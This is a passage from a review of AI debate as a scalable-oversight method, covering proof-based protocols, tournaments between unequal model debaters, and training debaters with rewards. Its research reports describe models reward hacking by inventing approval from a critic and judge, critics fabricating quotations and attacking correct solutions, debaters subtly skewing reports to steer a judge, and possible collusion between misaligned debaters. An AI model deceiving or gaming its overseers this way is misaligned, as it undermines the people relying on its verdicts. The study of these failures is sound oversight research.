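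These results assume debaters with unlimited computation, so they don't show that a weak honest side could find the mistake. They also assume the judge follows an explicit rule that both debaters know. Doubly-efficient debate uses its 19.9 million answers for a different purpose, to measure an uncertain human judgement precisely.

### What each guarantee assumes

The table lists what each protocol requires to guarantee the honest side's advantage. The dishonest side may have unlimited computation unless it is the prover in prover-estimator debate.

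| Protocol | Judge | Task | Honest side's minimum ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Checks one step correctly | Splits into steps that the judge can check | Must find the false half each time, which can take exponential computation |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Can collect enough human answers to measure one probability precisely | Has a full argument that people could check by reading all of it, and a result that small shifts in judgement barely change | Must redo every step and predict human answers accurately |
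| Prover-estimator debate | Decides the last subclaim correctly | Has a stable argument, if the honest side is the prover | A prover must know the answer to every subclaim, and an estimator needs more computation than its opponent |
| Block-sensitivity debate | Decides the last subclaim correctly | Has a stable argument, if the honest side is Alice | Alice must solve every subclaim she lists, and Bob must measure sensitivity and sample |

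All four treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so none of them corrects a mistake that people consistently make. Occasional mistakes matter too. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final subclaims, independently each time, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once over the 293 debates in the earlier example. The designer would have to compare her loss rate with the judge's error rate, which takes more debates.

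Even when a winning strategy exists, the debaters may be unable to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to work it out from the verdicts. On some problems, debaters who cooperate learn to give the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters who oppose each other never do. A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes. For any d above 1, there are problems on which the best learners make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong k times on those problems, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × k.

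One early attempt to train prover-estimator debate did not produce reliable learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long reading passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and what models learn when training adjusts them in small steps, and they don't consider it a refutation of the theory. They accept that small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

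*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the problem of unequal debaters by having only one AI system prove its answer to the judge. One of its protocols requires a task whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. Without an opponent, however, nobody looks for errors on the judge's behalf.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

A protocol can produce the right verdict and still let a debater influence what the judge believes about other things. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Many different true arguments may each be enough to win, so a debater can choose ones that suggest poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

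In doubly-efficient debate, some inaccuracies in a debater's reports are too small for an honest opponent to challenge successfully. One proof shows that a debater can consistently skew its reports in one direction within that margin while its chance of winning changes by less than 1.5 percentage points. Each report reveals little, but over a long debate the skew can reveal a lot about a question the judge never asked. More computation can give a debater more room to do this, so the stronger side may regain an advantage in shaping what the judge learns, even where the rules protect the verdict.

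Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a pattern of small deviations across many steps. This makes a consistent bias much easier to catch, but the judge has to check more steps. The change doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true arguments to present.

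## What experiments with unequal debaters and judges have measured

The protocols in the previous section come with proofs, but ordinary debate, in which the judge weighs two arguments, does not. Only experiments can show how often a weaker honest side wins. Most experiments vary the judge gap and let a model debate a copy of itself. The largest experiment to pit different models against each other dates from the winter of 2023–24. Companies have since replaced those models several times, so its figures are dated, but they are still the best available for checking the contest model.

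### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters could choose from up to 32 drafts of each speech. Others revised a speech after reading a critique of it. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could not see.

Khan and colleagues ran 40 of the 190 possible matches between debaters, mostly pairing those with similar records. In each match, the debaters argued 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time. The researchers used the resulting 80 win rates to calculate the ratings described earlier, in which the truth advantage grew with skill. A debater's rating depended more on the choice of model than on the number of drafts or critiques.

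The study's best-known results, 76% accuracy for model judges and 88% for human judges, come from debates separate from this tournament. In those debates, GPT-4-Turbo, with 16 drafts per speech, argued against a copy of itself. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, model judges scored 48% and human judges 60%. Because the two debaters were equally capable, the debate accuracies measure only the truth advantage, which was about 196 Elo points with the model judge and 346 with human judges.

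Even when the debaters were equally strong, the honest side's performance decided many debates. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge picked the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it did not properly answer its opponent. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Some debates could contain more than one of these errors. A weaker honest debater would presumably make the first two more often.

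### When the stronger debater had the false answer

For each match, the study's appendix lists the average of a debater's win rates when arguing for the true answer and for the false one. This average sets an upper limit on how often the weaker debater could have won when it was honest.

GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8 drafts in 81.9% of debates. Even if GPT-4-Turbo won every debate in which it had the true answer, it must have won 63.8% of those in which it had the false one to average 81.9%. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore won at most 36% of the debates in which it had the true answer. If having the true answer gave no advantage, it won 18% of them.

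The truth advantage was about 196 points between copies of GPT-4-Turbo and smaller for less persuasive debaters, so it probably averaged between 100 and 200 for this pair. The break-even formula then narrows the range for the capability gap to about 280 to 330 points, which means the weaker debater wins 26% to 32% of the time when honest.

In four of the 40 matches, the stronger debater won more than 75% on average, which is enough to prove that the honest side lost most debates against it:

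| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger side's average | Weaker side when honest, truth advantage 0 | 100 points | 200 points | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 86.5% | 14% | 20% | 24% | 27% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 drafts and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 drafts | 82.9% | 17% | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 drafts | 81.9% | 18% | 26% | 32% | 36% |
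| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 77.4% | 23% | 32% | 39% | 45% |

The columns for 100 and 200 points depend on the formula, but the last column is arithmetic and needs no assumption about how truth and skill combine.

Most of the 40 matches were much closer, and in 29 of them the stronger debater won less than 60% on average. With a truth advantage of 100 points, a weaker honest debater still wins at least half its debates unless its opponent's average is above 63%. With 200 points, that limit is about 70%. By this estimate, an honest debater would usually have lost to a stronger dishonest one in only five to seven of the matches, but the tournament's design deliberately avoided very uneven pairings.

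### What extra computation bought

In the last row of the table, the same model played both sides. The stronger debater's only advantage was writing 16 drafts of each speech instead of one, so the match measures how much extra computation helps a debater.

Its 77.4% average corresponds to a lead of about 214 points, or 53 for each doubling of the number of drafts. In Tullock's formula, that makes the exponent r about 0.44, close to the ½ used in the earlier examples. If the truth advantage were 100 points, a dishonest side would need about 3.7 times as many drafts as its honest opponent to win half the debates.

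GPT-4-Turbo gained much less from extra drafts. Going from 4 drafts to 16 added about 24 points, or 12 per doubling, and going from 16 to 32 added nothing measurable. Khan and colleagues suspect that the higher randomness setting they used for 32 drafts may have made the drafts too varied. A single value of r therefore can't describe both models, and the gain from extra drafts may run out before it cancels the truth advantage. Longer reasoning or better research might produce different gains.

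In a smaller tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge favoured the longer ones. They concluded that the judge was rewarding length itself, and imposed strict word limits in the main tournament.

### A truth advantage that did not clearly grow

Kenton and colleagues also paired unequal debaters in 2024, on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. The five debaters were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Gemma 7B, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that picked the best of four drafts. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the judge.

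All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended true answers. Unlike in the earlier tournament, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill. It may have risen slightly with persuasiveness on questions about a text that the judge could not see, but it showed no clear trend on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

The smaller experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, would have had trouble detecting an effect. It sampled 512 pairings, while the tournament's 40 matches contained more than 23,000 debates. Their debaters also gave only opening speeches, without seeing their opponents'. These debates could show that a true case sounds better than a false one, but not that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, because the debaters had no chance to rebut each other.

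Some of the measured differences in skill may come from the judge's preferences. Two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that models favour writing from their own family. Such a bias would put the honest side at a disadvantage if only the dishonest side came from the judge's family, even if their arguments were equally good.

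In both studies, arguing for the truth helped debaters on average, but the results differ on whether it helped better debaters more. As explained earlier, this difference matters less when only the dishonest side gets stronger.

### When the dishonest side believes its answer

Carro and colleagues found that a debater can also be stronger because it is arguing for what it believes. They tested four models on 145 questions that had no agreed answers. Every model debated every other on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates and had an overall rating of 111, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4 and lower ratings for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

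The position being argued often affected the verdict more than which model argued it. When debaters spoke at the same time, each question produced 24 verdicts across different pairs of models, with the sides swapped. On average, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of them. If it had chosen at random, the more common verdict would have made up about 58%. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. On a factual question, a judge this firmly inclined towards a false answer would often choose it even when the honest debater was stronger.

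Debaters may also choose a side because the judge is likely to favour it. In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then asked which position it wanted to defend. Models often switched to the position the judge was likely to prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no description of the judge.

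These questions had no correct answers, but Kenton and colleagues have some evidence from questions that did. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then identified which of two debating copies of the model defended the answer it had given. This answer was correct on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

Judges were less accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, so the dishonest side did better when it defended something the model believed. However, questions the model gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. Having an opponent still helped judges, who noticed the model's mistake much more often in debate than in a consultancy, where the model argued for its wrong answer unopposed.

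### When nobody answers the lie

A consultancy for a false answer, where one debater argues for it unopposed, resembles a debate in which the honest side is too weak to say anything useful. Comparing its results with those of a debate between equals gives a rough range for debates in which the honest side is weaker but can still make useful arguments.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides of the debates, so the debaters were equally capable, and it also acted as the consultant.

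Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. In consultancies, where GPT-4o argued without an opponent, judges were right in 37% of sessions when it argued for the wrong verdict and 84% when it argued for the right one. Adding a weaker, honest opponent should bring accuracy to between 37% and 70%, but no judge in this experiment saw such a debate.

About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds after a consultancy in which they heard only arguments for the wrong one. In debates, 12% to 20% of such judges switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been.

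The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then invited back 51 of the 68 participants, chosen partly for their thoughtful engagement, to judge the debates. These judges had more practice and may have been better to begin with. The honest side may also have had better evidence, even if the two copies of GPT-4o were equally persuasive. The researchers gave GPT-4o both reliable and misleading sources to cite, and found the reliable ones much easier to collect.

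In the fiction experiment by Khan and colleagues, consultants argued without an opponent. When they could choose from more drafts, those defending false answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending true ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training for honesty had left the models with more room to improve at deception. In debates between copies of the same model, the same kind of improvement made judges more accurate. The opponent's ability to respond therefore seems to determine whether added persuasiveness helps or harms the judge, which is a reason to worry about debates in which the opponent is weaker.

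### Weaker judges, equal debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* reports how often oversight succeeds at a given rating gap. In debate, that gap is between the judge and the debaters, so the results are not evidence about unequal debaters.

The researchers paired each judge model with each debater model and counted how often the judge chose the right answer. They gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, and plotted both against the model's general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then fitted the curve described earlier, which is flat, then rises, then flattens again, leaving out either flat part when the data did not justify it.

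On questions about common misconceptions, models' ratings as judges rose with general ability, while their ratings as debaters stayed level. From these trends, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calculates a 51.7% chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The calculation allows oversight in stages, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, and uses the number of stages that gives the best chance of all of them succeeding.

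The other three games had much lower success rates: 13.5% for finding the traitor in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation. But the comparison favors debate, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, and 51.7% is barely better than that. The 51.7% is also a projection, since the tested models span only 274 points. Each set of questions contained just 20.

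This design never pits a strong dishonest debater against a weak honest one, so the results don't measure what a stronger dishonest debater can do. When GPT-4o debates itself and the judge chooses wrongly, the result counts as a win for GPT-4o, even though one of its copies was defending the truth.

Other experiments suggest that a judge benefits from stronger debaters mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate itself before four judges. When only the debaters could read the relevant text, three judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered alone, but debate did not help Gemma 7B, the weakest. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

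Khan and colleagues also found that debate did not help when GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged general-knowledge questions that both could read in full. They thought Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments. But on the COVID-19 claims, the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged correctly after 70.7% of debates and GPT-4o after 69.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger gap in ability between debaters and judge does not always mean less accurate verdicts, and the conditions on critics and judges described earlier may explain part of the variation.

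### How well the contest model fits

The contest model assumes that rating leads add up, so if A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should lead C by 100. The tournament matches that share debaters provide a way to check this.

In two cases, adding the point differences from a chain of matches predicted how often one debater would beat another to within 3 percentage points. In the first chain, Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques trailed GPT-4-Turbo with one draft by 35 points. GPT-4-Turbo with one draft led Claude 2.1 with one draft by 57 points, Claude 2.1 with one draft led GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts by 54, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts led GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft by 214. These differences add up to a 290-point lead for Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques over GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft, which predicts that Claude would win 84% of the time. It won 86.5%. A similar chain of five matches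 predicts that GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8 drafts 80% of the time, and it won 82%.

One number per debater therefore predicts average results well, at least when the judge and the kind of question stay the same. This does not show that one number would also work for each side separately, because averaging over both sides could hide differences between them.

The results also support the model's prediction about judge sensitivity, that the judge most responsive to truth also rewards skill the most. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to three judges. In the match between GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8, the stronger debater won 82% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 75% with Claude 2.1 and 70% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Across the four most uneven matches, GPT-3.5-Turbo reacted to differences in skill about half as strongly as GPT-4-Turbo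 did. GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate judge in debates between copies of the same model.

People may not rank debaters the way model judges do. When Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by two weaker models, the judges were similarly accurate with both, although model judges had rated the two 139 points apart. We therefore can't use the 346-point truth advantage for human judges to work out how highly model judges would have to rate a dishonest debater for it to beat an honest one in front of a person.

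Verified quotations made GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge, as Skaperdas and Vaidya's version of the formula suggests. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only make arguments, more accurate when they could add verified quotations, and most accurate when they could use only quotations. Filtering out invented evidence increased the weight on truth, and removing the debaters' own words increased it further.

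The simple ratio formula does worse when the honest side is silent. It predicts that the truth then never wins, but when a consultant argued unopposed for the wrong verdict on COVID-19 claims, human judges still reached the right one 37% of the time. The judges had some knowledge of their own and could see that nobody was answering the consultant. A ratio formula could allow for the judges' knowledge by counting it as a fixed amount of effort on the honest side.

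Experiments have only partly tested the break-even rule. The honest debater lost most debates in at least four matches where the estimated capability gap exceeded the truth advantage, as the rule predicts. But Khan and colleagues assumed the same formula when they fitted separate ratings for true and false answers, so those ratings can't confirm it. A direct test would pit the same honest debater against increasingly strong dishonest ones and check whether each increase in the opponent's rating lowers the honest debater's odds of winning by the predicted amount.

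These experiments also leave the rest of the theory largely untested. Debaters had fixed allowances of words and drafts, so the experiments could not test discouragement. No one handicapped the stronger debater or varied a shared limit to see whether the weaker honest side won more often.

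## What happens to the balance when debaters are trained to win

The debaters in the experiments so far received no reward for winning. In training, each verdict becomes a reward, so the model learns to do whatever wins more often. Both sides may learn to find better evidence, or one may learn to exploit the judge before the other learns how to respond.

### Training with assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to debate questions about short stories hidden from the judge. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side and played out the debate from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

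The fully trained debater beat its starting version on 82.5% of questions, with each question argued twice so that each debater defended both answers. When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained version than with the starting one. Arnesen and colleagues did not report how often the starting version won with the true answer against the trained version with the false one.

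The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had before training. Consultants trained without an opponent quoted less, repeated themselves more and did not make the judge more accurate. But rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two opposing cases written independently, and one round of debate worked as well as two. Training improved the evidence more than it improved the debaters' ability to expose a false argument, which is the skill the original proposal relies on.

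The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that developers want the model itself to give more accurate answers, as well as a more accurate judge. A debater that has to defend whichever answer it receives is not learning to choose the right one.

### One model as author and critic

In their August 2026 experiment with one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both author and critic, Kenton and colleagues let the author choose its own answer to problems like those in mathematics competitions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

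When training with debate, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress. They compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone, without a critic, and with training on the correct answers. On problems kept out of training, the author's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

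The 2.1-point gain over the judge alone comes from comparing four debate runs with three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate had a clearer advantage after accuracy peaked. The author's accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but with the judge alone it fell while the author's reward kept rising, a pattern called reward hacking. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

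One problem concerned a boss who keeps adding letters to the top of a secretary's pile. The author wrongly assumed that the last letter would always be typed next and answered 128, when the correct answer was 704. It filled much of its solution with made-up approval from a critic and a judge, and the real judge accepted the answer. Without a critic in training, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

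### What the critic learned

The critic also exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in the early runs without a word limit, long critiques won almost every time and the author's accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage partly to the order of play, because the critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the author has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

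They tried limiting the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Unlike the shared caps discussed earlier, these limits did not apply to the author's solution. The limits covered only what the judge read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

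A short critique can be enough to expose an error that is easy to point out. In one debate, the author had to find the smallest value of an expression and answered about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no allowed numbers produce the author's value. The judge worked through the objection and rejected the solution. An error that takes several steps to explain might not fit within the word limit, and the judge could then accept a wrong answer.

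The critic also attacked correct solutions. It accused one author of contradicting itself about a special case in a problem on logarithms, but the judge checked the case and accepted the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded when it found no error, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution, because it received a higher reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

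Kenton and colleagues matched authors and critics from slightly different points in training to see whether either role was gaining an advantage. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the author for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither consistently beat earlier versions of its opponent. They also found no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

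The word limits therefore kept the two roles in balance for the whole run. But as the author improves, the critic is more often the dishonest side and has fewer real errors to practise on. When the author is right 74.7% of the time, the critic is the dishonest side in about three debates out of four.

### Why a one-sided game teaches little

An unbalanced game also slows learning. Many training methods have a model attempt the same problem several times, then reinforce the attempts that earned more than the average. If every attempt wins or every attempt loses, none earns more than the average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that such a problem contributes nothing to the update.

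Suppose the author earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins each attempt with probability p. The variance of the reward, which measures how much it differs between attempts, is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The critic's reward is one minus the author's, so it has the same variance. A one-sided game therefore slows learning for both the winner and the loser.

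Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the improvement from one training step can't exceed a limit proportional to this variance. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) similarly finds that the update is largest when p is 50%. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts all earn the same reward:

chance of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G

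With eight attempts, this chance is 0.8% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90% and 92% when p is 99%.

These figures apply to each problem separately. An author that always won on half the problems and always lost on the rest would win half of all debates and still learn nothing.

Variance is useful only if the author wins more often when its solution is correct. Suppose the author solves a problem correctly in half of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share A of the correct solutions and a share B of the wrong ones. Correctness then contributes (A − B)²/4 to the variance, and the rest comes from chance, style and persuasion.

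| Judge accepts correct solutions | Judge accepts wrong solutions | Author wins | Variance of reward | Part due to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 98% | 82% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 18% | 2% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |

In the second row, the author has learned to fool the judge, and in the third, the critic dominates. In both rows, the part due to correctness is 1/25 as large as in the balanced game.

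The same calculation helps explain the measure Kenton and colleagues used to track reward hacking, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if the two are unrelated. For win-or-lose verdicts, its square is the share of the variance that comes from correctness. In the balanced game above, the coefficient is 0.8 and the share is 64%. In their experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the author trained against the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

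### Where the comparison with effort stops

The earlier formula for effort in a contest also contains p(1 − p). When r is 1, each side's effort is V·p(1 − p), where V is the value of winning. Both formulas contain this product because a given improvement in a side's odds changes its chance of winning most when the contest is close.

But the discouragement effect is a choice to put in less effort, and a debater in a one-sided training game doesn't make that choice. It still writes full speeches and uses as much computation as before, so each debate costs the developer the same amount but produces less learning.

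The contest formula also predicts how much effort each side will settle on. The variance limits only how fast a debater can learn. It does not show which side will improve more or whether the gap between them will close.

The link between variance and learning also depends on the training method. Foster and colleagues note that one common method divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of the rewards. This makes the expected size of an update independent of the variance, as long as the rewards differ at all. The contest model has no equivalent adjustment.

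Graded rewards can also provide a training signal when one side is much stronger. With eight votes per solution, an author that always loses can still learn from the difference between two votes and none. Arnesen and colleagues trained some debaters on how much better one speech did than another, and others only on which speech did better. The first group won 67% to 71% of its debates against the second.

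A developer can also choose problems whose outcome is uncertain. When Foster and colleagues did this in ordinary mathematics training, the models matched the best accuracy of standard training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. For debate, choosing such problems is safer than giving each question its own handicap, because the handicap would cancel the advantage of being right.

### When the critic dominates but accuracy rises

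A judge that usually sides with the critic can still train a better author. In the third row of the table, a correct solution is nine times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the few wins push the author towards correct answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, likewise argues that the judge in debate training does not have to become more accurate as long as its verdicts remain informative on average.

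This may explain a result from a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Wells and colleagues also trained one model to write and criticise mathematics solutions before a weaker judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but as a critic it learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems explains much of the difference. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it weaker at the start. In their own experiment, both roles still had a lot to learn about the mathematics.

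The two experiments measure different kinds of success. If developers keep only the author, they may not mind a critic that bluffs. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But if someone later uses the trained critic in a real debate, its bluffing helps the dishonest side.

### Fabricated quotes and the right of reply

Bluffing worked much better against a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on invented quotations from the solution and false claims that the author had misread the problem. It added bold type and capital letters for emphasis, and it easily swayed the judge.

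The judge could have exposed these quotations by comparing them with the solution. Software that checked them, as in the debates about stories, would have prevented this trick but not the false claims about misreading.

With the weakened judge, allowing the author to reply also helped. Verdicts stayed reliable longest with a reply and were least reliable without a critic. The reply raised the author's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. In early tests with the normal judge, a reply made no difference because the verdicts were already staying reliable.

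The author's replies were also flawed, using capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides' arguments. Speaking last may also have helped the author, and Kenton and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the reply's content.

### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the author to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

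In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. It still invented errors in correct solutions after training, which is expected because the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution. The judge became less reliable, but the author's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions.

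The runs show that rewards can override a prompt, but this is a mild test because Kenton and colleagues did not try a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that already misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

### Whether the critic needs training

Training a critic alongside the author adds cost and can upset the balance, so a fixed critic would be simpler. Arcadia Alignment tested this idea in 2026 without training any model. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the author or the critic could choose the most successful of several solutions or critiques.

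Without a critic, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the author less accurate on programming problems. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Adding a reply improved it further on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Letting the critic choose the best of ten critiques made almost no difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

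A stronger critic helped most on programming problems where it could only just find a counterexample. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching network. For a network with two branches of length one, the program gave 6, but the correct answer is 5. A weak critic calculated 6 and found no fault. A stronger one calculated 4 and convinced the judge that the program was wrong. Both had miscalculated, and the more persuasive critic happened to reach the right verdict.

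Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the author. In their early tests, an author trained against a fixed critic did no better than one trained against the judge alone.

Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment could only select from solutions the model had already written, one problem at a time, so it could not observe a trick spreading from problem to problem during training, as impersonating the judge did. A fixed critic may be good enough to choose between ordinary solutions but unable to adapt once the author learns such a trick.

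### Why persuasion may spread faster than knowledge

A critic trained with the correct answers was slow to learn how to convince the judge. But when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to classify them reasonably well. An honest side may therefore lose even when it knows that an answer is wrong.

Tricks for persuading the judge may also transfer to new problems more easily than the mathematics needed to solve them. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of the training, without a critic, on a fifth of the problems. Models trained on correct answers did much better on the problems they had practised than on new ones. The difference in reward was much smaller for models trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while each problem may need its own mathematics.

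If the same is true of debate, a side with more training against a particular judge would have an advantage even on unfamiliar questions, because it could reuse what had worked on that judge before, while its opponent would have to find the relevant facts each time.
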